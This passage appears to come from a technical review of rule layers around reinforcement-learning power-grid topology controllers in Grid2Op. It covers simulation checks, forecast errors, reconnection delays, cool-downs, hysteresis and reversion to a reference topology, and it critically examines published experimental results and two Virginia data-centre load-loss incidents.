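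The 98.43% figure probably overstates how well the controller would do in ordinary use. It averages the highest points of the training curves from four runs, and the maximum of many noisy evaluations tends to be too high. The paper describes the test scenarios as a held-out tenth of the set in one place and as 101 training scenarios in another. Even if they were held out, the researchers used them to find the peak, so the score is not an independent test. The baseline also peaks at 7,250, 7,340 and 7,486 steps in different comparisons, a spread of about three percentage points, although its configuration appears to be the same in each.

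The PPO result may be too low for a fair comparison. In their own study, van der Sar and colleagues report that their combined PPO controller survived 96.85% of steps, and two variants survived 98.68% and 98.50%. These are averages for finished controllers, not training peaks. A controller that never acts survived 20.9% of steps in that study and 10.5% in the newer one, so the test conditions were not identical. Still, the results do not establish that tree search beats a well-tuned PPO controller on this grid.

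A small grid also makes it harder to tell good methods apart. In the van der Sar study, the greedy agent, which looks only one step ahead, completed every episode that had no opponent. The value of looking further ahead would be easier to see on a larger grid, where simple methods fail more often and the search has far more branches to cover.

### The cost in time

In the van der Sar study, the PPO controller is faster than the greedy agent because it skips the simulations. It took about 2 milliseconds per decision, against 365 for the greedy agent with an opponent. The greedy agent's time grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. Without an opponent, it took 32 milliseconds for 9 actions, 210 for 73, 370 for 133 and 488 for 178, or about 2.8 milliseconds per simulation for the larger sets. The PPO controller took between 2 and 5 milliseconds whatever the number of actions.

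These figures allow a rough estimate for the other checks on the 14-substation grid, which has 20 lines:

| Check | Simulated power flows | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of one action | 2 | 6 ms |
| Ranking of 20 actions | 21 | 59 ms |
| N-1 check of 20 actions | 400 | 1.1 s |
| Tree search with 250 simulations | 250 to 50,000 | 0.7 s to 2.3 min |

The range for tree search is wide because one simulation in the 2026 study can advance the grid by up to 200 steps. All of these times fit within Grid2Op's five-minute step. Designers could also shorten the search, since stopping earlier did not noticeably reduce survival in the 2026 study.

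The added simulation time is a bigger problem during training. The van der Sar controllers made 100,000 decisions, so simulating all 133 actions at each one would add about ten hours. Simulating 20 would add a little over an hour and a half.

Larger grids have many more possible actions, and each power flow calculation takes longer. Even if each calculation ran as fast as on the small grid, simulating all 66,918 actions on the 36-substation grid would take about three minutes, and repeating this for ten possible line losses would take about half an hour. A learned ranking is more useful on larger grids because it limits how many actions the program must simulate. Lehna and colleagues found that their learned controller, which ranked 508 actions and checked them in that order, was faster than a rule-based controller that worked through the same actions list by list.

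### When the forecast is wrong

A simulation check depends on accurate prediction. Lehna and colleagues note that Grid2Op's simulation is not fully accurate because it relies on forecasts. A cloud bank or a sudden change in wind can alter power flows between the calculation and the next step.

Some errors matter more than others. If demand is slightly higher everywhere than forecast, all the options may become worse by a similar amount, and the best one stays the best. An error in one region can reverse the order. In the invented example, C beats B by only 0.02, so a small regional error could make B the better choice. A rule with an absolute limit is sensitive to both kinds of error, because a predicted 0.98 can easily become 1.01. Designers can require a margin m, accepting an action only if

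ρ̂_max(a) < ρ̂_max(a₀) − m.

This prevents switching for a negligible predicted gain, but a large margin also rejects useful actions.

Fuxjäger and colleagues tested topology plans in futures that differed from the forecast. They used the 118-substation grid, where wind supplies about a quarter of the power, and made plans for each day from the original data. They then ran the plans in four altered futures. One raised all wind generation by 10%, and another lowered it by 10%. The other two raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other half. For each period of congestion, they compared the highest line loading under the plan with the highest loading if nobody acted.

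Over 75% of the topology actions still reduced congestion, but a small share did much worse than doing nothing, causing overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. A few such cases occurred with the original data, but the altered futures produced many more, often with larger overloads. An average over all actions would hide the risk that a few of them could cause a blackout.

The experiment is more relevant to day-ahead planning than to a check made five minutes ahead. The plans were fixed, whereas a live controller would detect the changed wind and could choose again. Forecast errors are also usually smaller over five minutes than over a day. Fuxjäger and colleagues describe the four futures as arbitrary and did not compare controllers with and without a simulation check. Their results therefore show that forecast error can make an apparently good action dangerous, but do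 not give a failure rate for live checks.

### What the simulator or the rule leaves out

A power flow calculation may leave out part of the physics to save time. A common shortcut is a linear approximation,

flow from i to j ≈ (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij,

where x_ij is the line's reactance, its opposition to changes in current. This treats all voltages as normal and ignores reactive power. Van der Sar and colleagues list these omissions among the weaknesses of many conventional methods for optimising topology.

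The linear approximation ignores reactive power, which still uses up a line's capacity. For example, a hypothetical line with a limit of 100 megavolt-amperes might carry 90 megawatts of active power and 50 megavars of reactive power. The approximation gives a loading of 0.90, but the actual total is √(90² + 50²), or about 103 megavolt-amperes, so the line is overloaded at 1.03.

A complete calculation does not help if the acceptance rule ignores part of its result. Grid2Op calculates voltages, but the rules in this section compare only line loadings. An action could relieve a line, push the voltage at a substation out of its safe range and still pass. Engineers can add a condition for every node i,

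V_min ≤ V̂_i(a) ≤ V_max,

where V̂_i(a) is the predicted voltage after action a. The competitions leave voltage control to the simulator, so their scores reveal little about how well a controller would meet this condition.

Both the full equations and the linear approximation describe a grid in a steady state. In the seconds after a switch operates, voltages and generator speeds can swing, and protective equipment may disconnect a line or generator before they settle. Either calculation can therefore give a safe steady state that the real grid never reaches. Checking for this requires a dynamic simulation, which calculates the changes over fractions of a second and takes much longer to run.

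### Short-sighted choices

A one-step check can reject the first move of a good sequence, as it did with option A. It can also accept a series of actions that each look helpful but achieve little together. Lehna and colleagues describe a July week in which their improved rule-based controller kept changing the topology. They suggest it had to act repeatedly because the loading was fluctuating around the activation threshold of 0.9. The learned controller handled the same period with a different action and stayed closer to the original topology. This single example shows that choosing the lowest loading at each step does not necessarily produce a stable grid.

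Tree search looks further ahead, so it depends more on the forecast. A branch that covers 200 steps needs production and consumption figures for almost 17 hours. *Learning to Run Power Networks* does not specify whether its search uses forecasts or the scenario's actual future values. If it uses the actual values, a real controller could not be expected to match its results. The paper also compares horizons of 20, 100, 200 and 500 steps for the value estimate, and training was least stable with the longest.

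### One simulator for training, checking and scoring

Most of these studies use Grid2Op to train the controller, check its actions and score it. Forecasts may differ from what happens next, but the grid model is the same in all three steps. Suppose the model sets a line's thermal limit 10% above the real one. The controller learns to use the extra capacity, and the experiment cannot reveal the mistake because the check and the final test both use the same wrong limit.

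The controller that placed second in the robustness track of the 2020 competition scored 52.42 there. Lehna and colleagues found that it performed poorly on a later version of Grid2Op with all 30 random seeds they tried, and Chauhan and colleagues list a score of 3.96 for it on the scenarios supplied to competitors. Neither paper identifies the cause, which may be a software incompatibility rather than a change in the simulated physics. In either case, the competition score was a poor guide to the controller's performance under slightly different conditions.

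A more demanding test would score the controller on a grid model that differs from the one used in training and in the simulation check. Researchers could change the lines' resistances or thermal limits, for example, without giving the check the new values. Fuxjäger and colleagues altered the wind, which tests errors in the injections, but they kept the same grid model, so their experiment could not expose errors in that model.

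## Reconnection delays and cool-down periods

A controller may be unable to take a good action it has found because the equipment must wait before it can operate again. Three waiting times are easy to confuse because each temporarily prevents the controller from switching a line or substation.

| Waiting time | What starts it | Who sets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnection delay | Protection trips an overloaded line | The test environment, or protection engineers and operators on a real grid | Keeps the line out until it is safe to use |
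| Cool-down period | The controller switches a line or rearranges a substation | The test environment, in imitation of real equipment | Limits how often the same equipment operates |
| Switching pause | The rule layer makes a change | The designer of the rule layer | Stops the rules from switching back and forth |

The designer can shorten a switching pause or waive it in an emergency, but an action that breaks the reconnection delay or the cool-down period is always illegal. Switching pauses are less common in published controllers, though the winner of the 2022 competition enforces a minimum time between returns to the reference topology.

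### The default values in Grid2Op

Grid2Op's *Parameters* lists the settings that control these waits. A line that trips after two steps (ten minutes) of tolerated overload stays out of service for ten steps (50 minutes). The cool-down period is zero by default for both lines and substations, so it has no effect unless an environment sets a longer one. With a cool-down of c steps, the controller can operate the same line or substation once every c + 1 steps, so a cool-down of one step allows an operation every second step.

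Each test environment can override these defaults, and published descriptions sometimes differ. Van der Sar and colleagues give the overload tolerance as three steps in their survey of training methods but as two in the settings for their own experiments. They also leave the remaining cool-down time out of the network's measurements because it is irrelevant on the 14-substation grid, which is consistent with a cool-down of zero. Anyone comparing scores from two environments should check their parameters first, because a tolerance of three steps instead of two gives a controller 50% more time to relieve an overload.

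The trip settings also affect what a controller learns. In one experiment, van der Sar and colleagues began training with protection switched off, so that no line tripped however heavily it was loaded. They then let a line trip only after 15 steps at more than twice its limit, and finally applied the normal settings. The controllers survived longer at first, but quickly fell to about the baseline level once the normal settings took effect. After training, they completed 81.6% of episodes without an opponent, compared with 78.6% for the baseline. That difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the method cut training time by 15 to 20%.

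### Why it can pay to open a line early

Protection keeps a line out for 50 minutes, but a controller that opens the same line itself may be able to close it again much sooner. Suppose a line becomes moderately overloaded at 12:00 and no topology change can relieve it. The table shows the earliest times the line can return under Grid2Op's defaults and with a three-step cool-down.

| Choice | Line leaves service | Earliest return |
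|---|---|---|
| Wait for the protective trip | 12:10 | 13:00 |
| Open the line at once, no cool-down | 12:00 | 12:05 |
| Open the line at once, three-step cool-down | 12:00 | 12:20 |

If k is the number of overloaded steps allowed and R is the reconnection delay, opening the line at once brings its earliest return forward by

k + R − (c + 1) steps.

With k = 2, R = 10 and c = 3, the gain is eight steps, or 40 minutes. If the environment allows three steps of overload, the line trips at 12:15 and returns at 13:05, so the gain rises to 45 minutes.

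The gain from opening the line early depends on how likely it is to trip. With a three-step cool-down, opening the line takes it out of service for 20 minutes, whereas waiting takes it out for 50 minutes, but only if it trips. Opening early therefore reduces the expected time out of service when the probability of a trip is above 20/50, or 40%. If demand is about to fall, the overload may clear by itself within ten minutes, and the line can stay in service.

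A more serious objection is that the other lines must immediately carry the opened line's power. If they lack the capacity, opening the line early starts a cascade ten minutes sooner, and those ten minutes might have been enough to find another remedy.

### The reconnection rule

Once a line's waiting time is over, most rule layers put it back into service. Grid2Op includes a simple controller, RecoPowerlineAgent, that does only this. As Grid2Op's source code shows, it works as follows:

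```
1. List every line that is out of service and whose
   remaining waiting time is zero.
2. If the list is empty, do nothing.
3. Otherwise, simulate the reconnection of each line
   on the list.
4. Reconnect the line with the highest simulated reward.
```

The program reads a single countdown for each line, so it follows the same procedure after a trip, an attack by the opponent or planned maintenance.

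The program may do nothing only when the list is empty. If one line is available, the program reconnects it even if the simulator predicts an overload. In an invented example, a town receives power by two routes that share the load equally. One is a single line, A, with a limit of 110 megawatts. The other consists of lines L and M in series, and M has a limit of 40 megawatts. L disconnects when the town is using 60 megawatts, and by the time L is available again, consumption has risen to 100. Line A carries all of it, at 91% of its limit. Reconnecting L sends 50 megawatts through M, overloading it at 125% of its limit.

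A rule layer can avoid this by including "do nothing" among the simulated options. Van der Sar and colleagues' version would also avoid it, because it requires a predicted improvement. L would then stay out of service until consumption fell below 80 megawatts or another change freed capacity on M.

Grid2Op also has a variant for environments that divide the grid into areas and allow one line operation in each. It reconnects one available line per area in the same step, so it can restore a damaged grid faster. It picks the first available line in the simulator's numbering and does not simulate the result, so it would not detect when two reconnections that are harmless separately would together overload a third line. Its areas must also match those in the environment's rules, or it may try to reconnect two lines in the same area, which is illegal.

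### How much reconnection helps

Van der Sar and colleagues trained one set of PPO controllers with no line-switching rules, one with reconnection alone, and one with both reconnection and early disconnection. They then ran each set under all three conditions. The table gives the average share of steps survived with an opponent.

| Controllers | Rules in use | Trained with neither rule | Trained with reconnection | Trained with both |
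|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without opponent | Neither | 2.44% | 2.40% | 2.35% |
| | Reconnection | 4.81% | 4.69% | 4.45% |
| | Both | 4.83% | 4.60% | 4.82% |
| Trained with opponent | Neither | 3.75% | 2.54% | 2.62% |
| | Reconnection | 5.48% | 5.74% | 5.64% |
| | Both | 5.66% | 5.83% | 5.87% |

Reconnection roughly doubled survival for controllers trained without an opponent. Those trained with neither rule lasted for 2.44% of a 28-day episode (about 16 hours) on their own and 4.81% (about 32 hours) with reconnection. The share of steps with an overload fell from 1.67% to 0.66%, but no controller completed an episode.

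The rule helps because, without it, a line stays out after the opponent's attack ends unless a substation change happens to reconnect it, so disconnected lines accumulate. Van der Sar and colleagues counted three to four reconnections per episode with an opponent. At two attacks a day, a controller that survives for 39 hours faces about three attacks, so nearly all of the reconnections probably follow an attack.

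Without an opponent, the rule almost never took effect. Line-switching rules took effect fewer than 0.05 times per episode at the start of training and fewer than 0.005 times, or less than once in 200 episodes, by the end. Controllers trained without an opponent completed between 76.2% and 81.4% of episodes in eight of the nine combinations. Rules that take effect so rarely cannot cause a five-point difference, so this range is a useful rough indication of how much the results vary by chance.

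In the ninth combination, controllers trained with both rules but run with neither completed 64.6% of episodes, compared with 81.4% when they kept the reconnection rule. They also used about twice as many different substation configurations. This result is harder to explain, because removing the rules should not have had this effect if they acted as rarely as the counts suggest. The study offers no explanation, so the result is weak evidence that a controller comes to depend on line-switching rules in calm conditions.

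The evidence that controllers depend on the rule is better under attack. Controllers trained with both an opponent and the reconnection rule survived 5.74% of steps (about 39 hours) with the rule and 2.54% (about 17 hours) without it. Controllers trained under attack without the rule survived 3.75% (about 25 hours) when they ran without it. They had apparently learned to cope somewhat with missing lines, perhaps by choosing substation configurations that reconnect a line as a side effect. Adding the rule after training raised their survival to 5.48%, close to the 5.74% for controllers trained with it.

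Engineers can therefore add an automatic reconnection rule to a trained controller with little loss of performance, but removing the rule from a controller that has always trained with it is risky, because that controller has had little training on a grid where lines stay out. The same risk arises if the rule stops working in operation, for example because the remote control of a switch fails.

The rule also improves training under attack. When the researchers tested the opponent-trained controllers in calm conditions, those trained without reconnection completed 18 to 20% of episodes. Those trained with it completed 35 to 37%, and keeping the rule on during the test made almost no difference. This is probably because, without reconnection, the training grid soon loses several lines for good, so the controllers learn mostly about damaged grids. Automatic reconnection gives them more experience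 with a nearly intact grid.

### Why early disconnection added little

The rule for opening overloaded lines comes from Chauhan and colleagues' controller, where it was used to prevent permanent damage. Van der Sar and colleagues tested it because of the ten-step reconnection delay instead. Their version considers opening a line that has been overloaded for several steps in a row, and opens it only if a simulation predicts a benefit. They tested the rule only with reconnection, because otherwise the lines it opened would have stayed out permanently.

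A trained controller's rule layer used early disconnection about once in 100 episodes with an opponent, and less often without one. Adding early disconnection to reconnection changed steps survived by −0.09 to +0.36 percentage points. For the controllers trained under attack, all three changes were positive, but the largest was 0.23 points, or about an hour and a half. Early disconnection was probably too rare to have caused these gains. It added roughly a millisecond to each decision with an opponent because the program has to simulate the disconnection.

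Results for the controllers that combined the best settings are also unclear. Removing early disconnection raised the share of episodes completed without an opponent from 94.0% to 95.4%, but lowered the share of steps survived with an opponent from 8.65% to 8.27%.

The acceptance test may explain why the rule was so seldom used. Early disconnection returns a line to service up to an hour sooner, but a simulation of only the next step misses this benefit and shows only the immediate drawback, that the line's power moves to other lines. The test therefore rejects the action unless those lines have plenty of spare capacity. If van der Sar and colleagues used a one-step comparison here, as they did for the greedy agent, their experiment did not really test the waiting-time argument. A better test would simulate both choices for at least 12 steps, to cover the two steps before the trip and the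 ten-step delay.

### Hysteresis

A line that opens and closes repeatedly is a sign that the rules conflict. One common remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching something on and off. For example, a room thermostat may start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so a small fluctuation around 20 doesn't switch the heating on or off.

For a learned controller, the rule could be:

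- switch to active mode if ρ_max > ρ_on;
- switch to inactive mode if ρ_max < ρ_off;
- otherwise, keep the present mode.

Here ρ_on is higher than ρ_off. If the controller starts inactive and the highest loading is successively 0.94, 0.96, 0.94, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.96, the mode changes five times with a single threshold of 0.95. With ρ_on = 0.95 and ρ_off = 0.80, it changes once.

The same idea can improve the reconnection rule. The rule layer could require a line's predicted loading to be below 0.90, rather than 1, before reconnecting it. A small rise in demand would then not immediately overload the line again.

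Hysteresis filters out small fluctuations, but it fails when the switching itself moves the loading across the whole band. Suppose a line's loading is 1.05 when it is in service, and the highest loading in the grid drops to 0.75 when it is out. A rule that opens the line above 1.00 and closes it below 0.80 will alternate between the two indefinitely. Lowering the closing threshold to 0.70 would end the cycle, and so would simulating each reconnection beforehand, since the simulation would predict the return to 1.05. A switching pause would only slow the cycle down.

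### The average dwell-time condition

Another reason to limit switching, from control theory, is that a system that is stable in each of its configurations can still become unstable if it switches between them too quickly. Every switch can disturb the system, and the disturbances build up if the next switch comes before the last disturbance has died down.

The theory measures a disturbance with a function V, which is zero at the desired operating point and positive everywhere else. Each configuration may have its own version of V. The condition needs two numbers:

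- λ is the rate at which V shrinks while the configuration stays the same. After a time t, V is at most e^(−λt) times its starting value.
- μ is the largest factor by which V can grow at a switch, with μ ≥ 1.

After N switches in a time T, the two effects combine to give

V(T) ≤ μ^N · e^(−λT) · V(0).

Now let the rules limit the number of switches in any period of length T to

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ,

where τ is the average dwell time, the average time between switches in the long run, and N₀ allows for a short burst. Substituting this limit gives

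V(T) ≤ μ^(N₀) · e^((ln μ/τ − λ)T) · V(0).

The disturbance dies out if the exponent is negative, which requires

τ > ln μ / λ.

Suppose a disturbance shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per minute and can double at each switch. The condition then requires an average dwell time above ln 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9 minutes. Switching every ten minutes gives six switches in an hour, and the bound on V falls to 2⁶ · e⁻⁶, or about 16% of its starting value. Switching every five minutes gives twelve, and the bound rises to 2¹² · e⁻⁶, or about ten times the starting value. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system may still be stable with the faster switching, but this calculation can't guarantee it.

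A designer can enforce the limit with a budget. The rule layer starts with N₀ permitted changes, uses one for each change it makes, and gains another every τ minutes, up to a maximum of N₀. With N₀ = 2 and τ = 30, it can make two changes in quick succession, but after that it averages no more than one every half hour. This is more flexible than a fixed 30-minute pause, which would block the second change in a remedy that involves two substations.

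Grid2Op's cool-down period applies to each line and substation separately, so it does not enforce an average dwell time for the grid as a whole. With a three-step cool-down, a controller can rearrange substations 1, 2, 3 and 4 in consecutive steps and then return to substation 1, so it can change the topology every five minutes without breaking any rule.

The condition is also hard to apply to the experiments with learned grid controllers. It assumes that every configuration is stable around the same operating point and that engineers know λ and μ. Grid2Op does not simulate the transition between steady states, so disturbances cannot build up this way in its simulations. Satisfying the condition would not prevent overloads either, because a grid can be overloaded in a steady state. The theory is more useful for equipment with slow dynamics, such as a cooling plant, where temperatures may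 still be changing when the next command arrives.

### When a wait blocks a correction

During a long cool-down, the controller cannot undo a mistake. In the example of the line that became overloaded at 12:00, assume a three-step cool-down. The rule layer opens the line at once and closes it at 12:20, on the assumption that the peak in demand is over. But the peak has not passed, and the line is overloaded again. Closing the line has started a new cool-down, so the rule layer cannot reopen it until 12:40. Protection trips the line at 12:30, and the reconnection delay keeps it out until 13:20. If the rule layer had never intervened, the line could have returned at 13:00.

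With no cool-down, the rule layer could have reopened the line at 12:25 and tried again later. Getting the decision right before switching is therefore more important when equipment limits force a wait. Ideally, the simulation should cover the whole period in which the controller cannot reverse its choice. Here that means predicting the line's loading for the 20 minutes after it closes, instead of the usual five.

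Designers have more freedom with a switching pause, because they can let the rule layer override it whenever a line is above its limit. The pause then prevents only optional changes. However, an action that causes an overload also cancels the pause, so a rule layer that moves the same overload back and forth between two lines would keep switching without pausing. The budget of switches can limit this if the designer reserves a few for emergencies.

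### Waiting times on real grids

On real transmission lines, the reconnection delay can be much shorter or much longer than Grid2Op's 50 minutes. After a fault, many lines try to reconnect automatically within a second, because the cause is often brief, such as a lightning strike. If several attempts fail, the line locks out until people have dealt with the problem.

The benchmark imposes a longer reconnection delay after a trip than after a deliberate opening, which has some basis in practice. After a trip, operators may need to find out whether the line is damaged, but after a planned opening they already know why it is out. The size of the difference is a modelling choice, so a controller that learned to open lines early because it saves 40 minutes in the simulator could have learned a habit that is worth much less on a real grid.

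IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting solar panels, batteries and similar equipment to distribution grids, also sets an enter-service delay to keep equipment from reconnecting before the grid has settled. After an outage, the equipment must wait until voltage and frequency are back within their permitted ranges, and then by default for another 300 seconds, the length of one step in Grid2Op. The grid operator can set this additional wait to between 0 and 600 seconds.

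Waiting rules can also interact across organisational boundaries. *Incident Review* (2025), from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes an example in Virginia on 10 July 2024. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent fault. The line's automatic controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The first attempt, at both ends together, came half a second after the fault, and the last came 82 seconds after it. Protection cleared the fault correctly every time, within 66 milliseconds, but the local voltage dipped sharply each time, six times in all.

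Many data centres in the area count voltage dips. If three occur within a minute, they transfer to backup power and stay there until staff reconnect them by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this design "3 strikes you're out". In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of consumption lost in total left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of data centres that disconnected at 60.

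The sudden loss of consumption raised frequency and voltage. Neither reached a dangerous level, though operators had to disconnect equipment that supports the voltage. NERC attributes most of the lost load to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counters. Each rule is reasonable by itself, since quick reconnection restores a line after a brief fault and the counter protects computers from an unreliable supply. A delay of more than a minute after the first failed reconnection attempt might have avoided the problem, because the third dip would then have come too late to complete a count of three within a minute.

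A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line in the same region. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power, the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. The first 2,970 megawatts left 24 seconds after the fault, following several failed attempts to reconnect the line. The resulting high voltage caused more data centres to transfer. This time the customers returned their load within 30 minutes. The sequence resembles the one in 2024, but the findings are preliminary and do not establish that counters were responsible. PJM thinks the data centres disconnect too early.

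Both events are relevant because they involved fixed rules with timers that different organisations had set for different purposes, although neither involved a learned controller. A Grid2Op experiment could not have revealed the problem, because consumption in Grid2Op follows a schedule and does not react to a voltage dip. An engineer who adds automatic reconnection to a learned controller would need to find out separately how nearby customers' equipment responds to repeated reconnection attempts.

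Reconnection also needs a limit, because if every data centre reconnected at once, demand would suddenly rise by as much as it had fallen. NERC recommends that grid operators agree on how fast large customers may reconnect, and that engineers consider the possible loss of load when they set a line's reconnection delays. According to Wharton, NERC expects minimum requirements for how data centres ride through voltage dips to become part of a reliability standard in 2027.

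## Returning to a reference state

Automatic reconnection puts lines back into service, but it leaves bus splits in place. A split that relieved an overload on Monday evening stays until another action changes that substation, and an overload on Tuesday may lead to a second split at another substation. Each action suited the flows at the time, but after several of them the grid may be in a configuration that nobody has studied.

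When the grid is calm, a reversion rule undoes the controller's topology changes by returning substations to the reference topology, in which all the elements of each substation share one busbar. Engineers can study this configuration in detail. It is also usually robust, because every element can use every line at the substation, whereas splitting the elements between busbars closes off some of those paths. The rule assumes that the grid is most stable in this configuration, an assumption the experiments only partly support.

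### Topology depth

Topology depth measures how far the grid has moved from the reference:

depth = number of substations whose configuration differs from the reference

A grid in the reference topology has depth 0. Depth does not depend on the size of each change, so a substation with one element on the second busbar counts the same as one with five.

The number of possible configurations grows quickly with depth, the number of substations that are not in their reference configuration. A hypothetical grid with ten substations, each with five alternatives to its reference configuration, has 50 topologies at depth 1, 1,125 at depth 2 and 787,500 at depth 5. An engineer could examine 50 topologies one by one, but not 787,500. Van der Sar and colleagues' baseline PPO controllers reached a maximum depth of 5 on average.

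*HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to stay close to the reference in simulation. Grid2Op's power flow calculation sometimes finds no solution when the grid is far from its original topology, and the episode then ends as a failure. The missing solution may mean a real grid could not operate in that state either, or it may be only a numerical problem. Some of the benefit of reversion in these experiments could therefore come from avoiding numerical failures in the solver.

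### The rule step by step

A typical reversion rule runs after the rule layer has chosen its other actions for the time step:

```
1. If ρ_max is at or above the revert threshold, stop.
2. List the substations that differ from the reference.
   If there are none, stop.
3. Simulate the action already chosen for this step, which is
   usually "do nothing", and record the highest loading.
4. For each substation on the list, simulate its return and
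   record the highest loading.
5. Take the return with the lowest loading. Carry it out if
   that loading is lower than the one from step 3.
```

At depth 5 this takes six simulations. With one substation change per step, a full return takes at least 25 minutes.

The rule tests one substation at a time, so it can get stuck. Suppose undoing either of two splits alone would overload a line, but undoing both would be harmless. The rule rejects each return, and the grid stays at depth 2. A program that simulates both changes together could find the return to the reference state, but it would also have to check that the grid can tolerate the five minutes between them.

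### Conditions in published controllers

Van der Sar and colleagues list revert thresholds for nine controllers. Three use 0.95, three use 0.90, one uses 0.85 and two use 0.80. Lehna and colleagues (2023) chose 0.80 because it is clearly below 0.90, the threshold at which their greedy controller activates. The margin between the two thresholds is a form of hysteresis. The winner of the 2022 competition combines a threshold of 0.90 with a minimum interval between reversions.

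Reversion can also depend on the time of day. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) allows it only between 3 and 6 a.m., when demand is usually low. The three hours contain 36 time steps, enough to return every substation on the paper's 14-substation grid. But a split made at 7 a.m. stays for at least 20 hours unless the learned controller changes it. A suitable window also depends on local conditions, since a grid with strong wind at night may be under more stress at 4 a.m. than at noon. Every controller tested in the paper had the rule, so the results do not measure how much it helps.

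Two controllers that learn by imitation have no reversion rule, but their designers split the scenarios into single days that each start from the reference topology, which has a similar effect. This reset requires no switching, whereas a real grid would have to be switched back one substation at a time and remain safe throughout. One 2020 competition entry instead added a reward during training for closeness to the reference topology, which encourages the controller to return on its own.

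The published thresholds do not all refer to the same quantity. The 2023 controller of Lehna and colleagues applies its limit of 0.80 to the present loading, and returns only if simulation also shows a better result than keeping the present topology. De Mol and colleagues apply their limit of 0.90 to the loading that the simulator predicts after the return, so the return must be safe but does not have to be an improvement.

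This difference can decide whether the grid returns at all. In the earlier example of two generators that supply a town through lines A and B, A carries 70% of the power on a single busbar and 60% after the split. If the generators' shares of the output stay the same as the town's consumption changes, A is always the more heavily loaded line:

| Consumption | Loading of A, single busbar | Loading of A, split |
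|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 80 MW | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 90 MW | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 100 MW | 1.08 | 0.92 |

At night, when the town uses 40 megawatts, the split still gives the lower loading, so a rule that reverts only when this lowers the loading keeps the split. But if A then fails, the larger generator loses its only connection, which ends a Grid2Op episode. On a single busbar, line B would carry all 40 megawatts at 80% of its limit, so the reference topology is safer here even though its loading is higher. A rule with a safety limit of 0.90 would return to it, and so would a rule that compares the two configurations with an N-1 check.

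### Results without an opponent

Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO controllers without reversion and with revert thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. They ran each set under all four conditions, with the activation threshold at its usual 0.95. The table shows the share of episodes completed without an opponent.

| Revert threshold in use | Trained without reversion | Trained at 0.80 | Trained at 0.90 | Trained at 0.95 |
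|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversion | 78.6% | 54.4% | 34.0% | 38.2% |
| 0.80 | 77.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| 0.90 | 78.4% | 80.6% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| 0.95 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

The best result, 88.8%, comes from training with a threshold of 0.90 and running with one of 0.95. It is ten points above the baseline and well above the 76% to 81% that most of the line-switching variants scored. The three neighbouring combinations are almost as good, though all four results come from only two sets of five networks. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest that performance improves when the training threshold is slightly lower than the running threshold. The evidence for this is thin, since using 0.95 for both gives 87.6%, only 1.2 points below the best result.

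Networks trained without the reversion rule did no better when it was added afterwards, completing between 77.6% and 78.4% of episodes, compared with 78.6% before. Networks trained with the rule at 0.90 completed only 34.0% of episodes when it was removed, probably because they had little practice with configurations that the rule normally clears away.

The rule had these effects although it rarely acted. Trained controllers returned substations to the reference state about twice per episode with a threshold of 0.80, and three or four times with 0.90 or 0.95. Their episodes lasted around 7,000 steps, or 24 days, so even the higher thresholds led to only about one return a week. Training at 0.80 brought no clear gain.

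It is unclear how so few returns could prevent so many failures. The rule did not keep the controllers near the reference, since the maximum depth in the best combination was still 5, and overloads rose from 0.008% to 0.016% of time steps. The rule may have shortened the periods the grid spent at high depth, but the study reports only the maximum depth.

Reversion also helped less in a better controller. When van der Sar and colleagues combined their best settings, the controller completed 94.0% of episodes with reversion and a version trained without it completed 91.2%, a gap small enough to be noise.

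### Results for controllers trained with an opponent

The results are weaker and less consistent for controllers trained under attack. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of episodes completed without an opponent, and the second is the share of steps survived with one.

| Revert threshold in use | Trained without reversion | Trained at 0.80 | Trained at 0.90 | Trained at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
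| No reversion | 35.4% / 5.74% | 33.4% / 2.64% | 31.6% / 2.69% | 59.6% / 2.56% |
| 0.80 | 32.0% / 5.19% | 36.0% / 5.62% | 29.4% / 6.07% | 54.6% / 6.18% |
| 0.90 | 31.6% / 5.59% | 35.8% / 6.46% | 29.2% / 6.03% | 57.2% / 6.09% |
| 0.95 | 31.0% / 5.72% | 36.0% / 6.15% | 31.2% / 5.86% | 56.8% / 6.26% |

Under attack, the best combination survived 6.46% of steps, compared with 5.74% for the baseline, a difference of about five hours in a 28-day episode. Across the nine combinations that used reversion both in training and in operation, the average gain was a little over two hours. The rule took effect only 0.2 to 0.4 times per episode, since few of these grids lasted long enough to become calm after a substation change. Removing reversion from the combined controller for this setting lowered survival from 8.65% to 7.98%, or by about four and a half hours. Reversion improved survival in all three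 comparisons, but the gains are too small to be convincing.

In calm conditions, the networks trained at 0.95 completed between 54.6% and 59.6% of episodes, while all the others completed 29% to 36%. They did best with the rule switched off, so the rule's action during the test cannot explain their advantage. Training with frequent reversion may have produced better networks, but training at 0.90 brought no gain, and a lucky set of five seeds is just as plausible.

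The lowest survival figures under attack, around 2.6% for networks that lost the rule after training, look suspicious. A rule that acts at most 0.4 times per episode is unlikely to account for more than half of a controller's survival time. The results also closely match those for controllers that lost automatic line reconnection after training under attack, which survived 2.54% of steps and spent a similar share of time in overload, about 2%. Line reconnection may have been off in these runs too, in which case the figures are weak evidence about reversion. That would not explain the fall to 34.0% in calm conditions, where lines almost never needed reconnecting.

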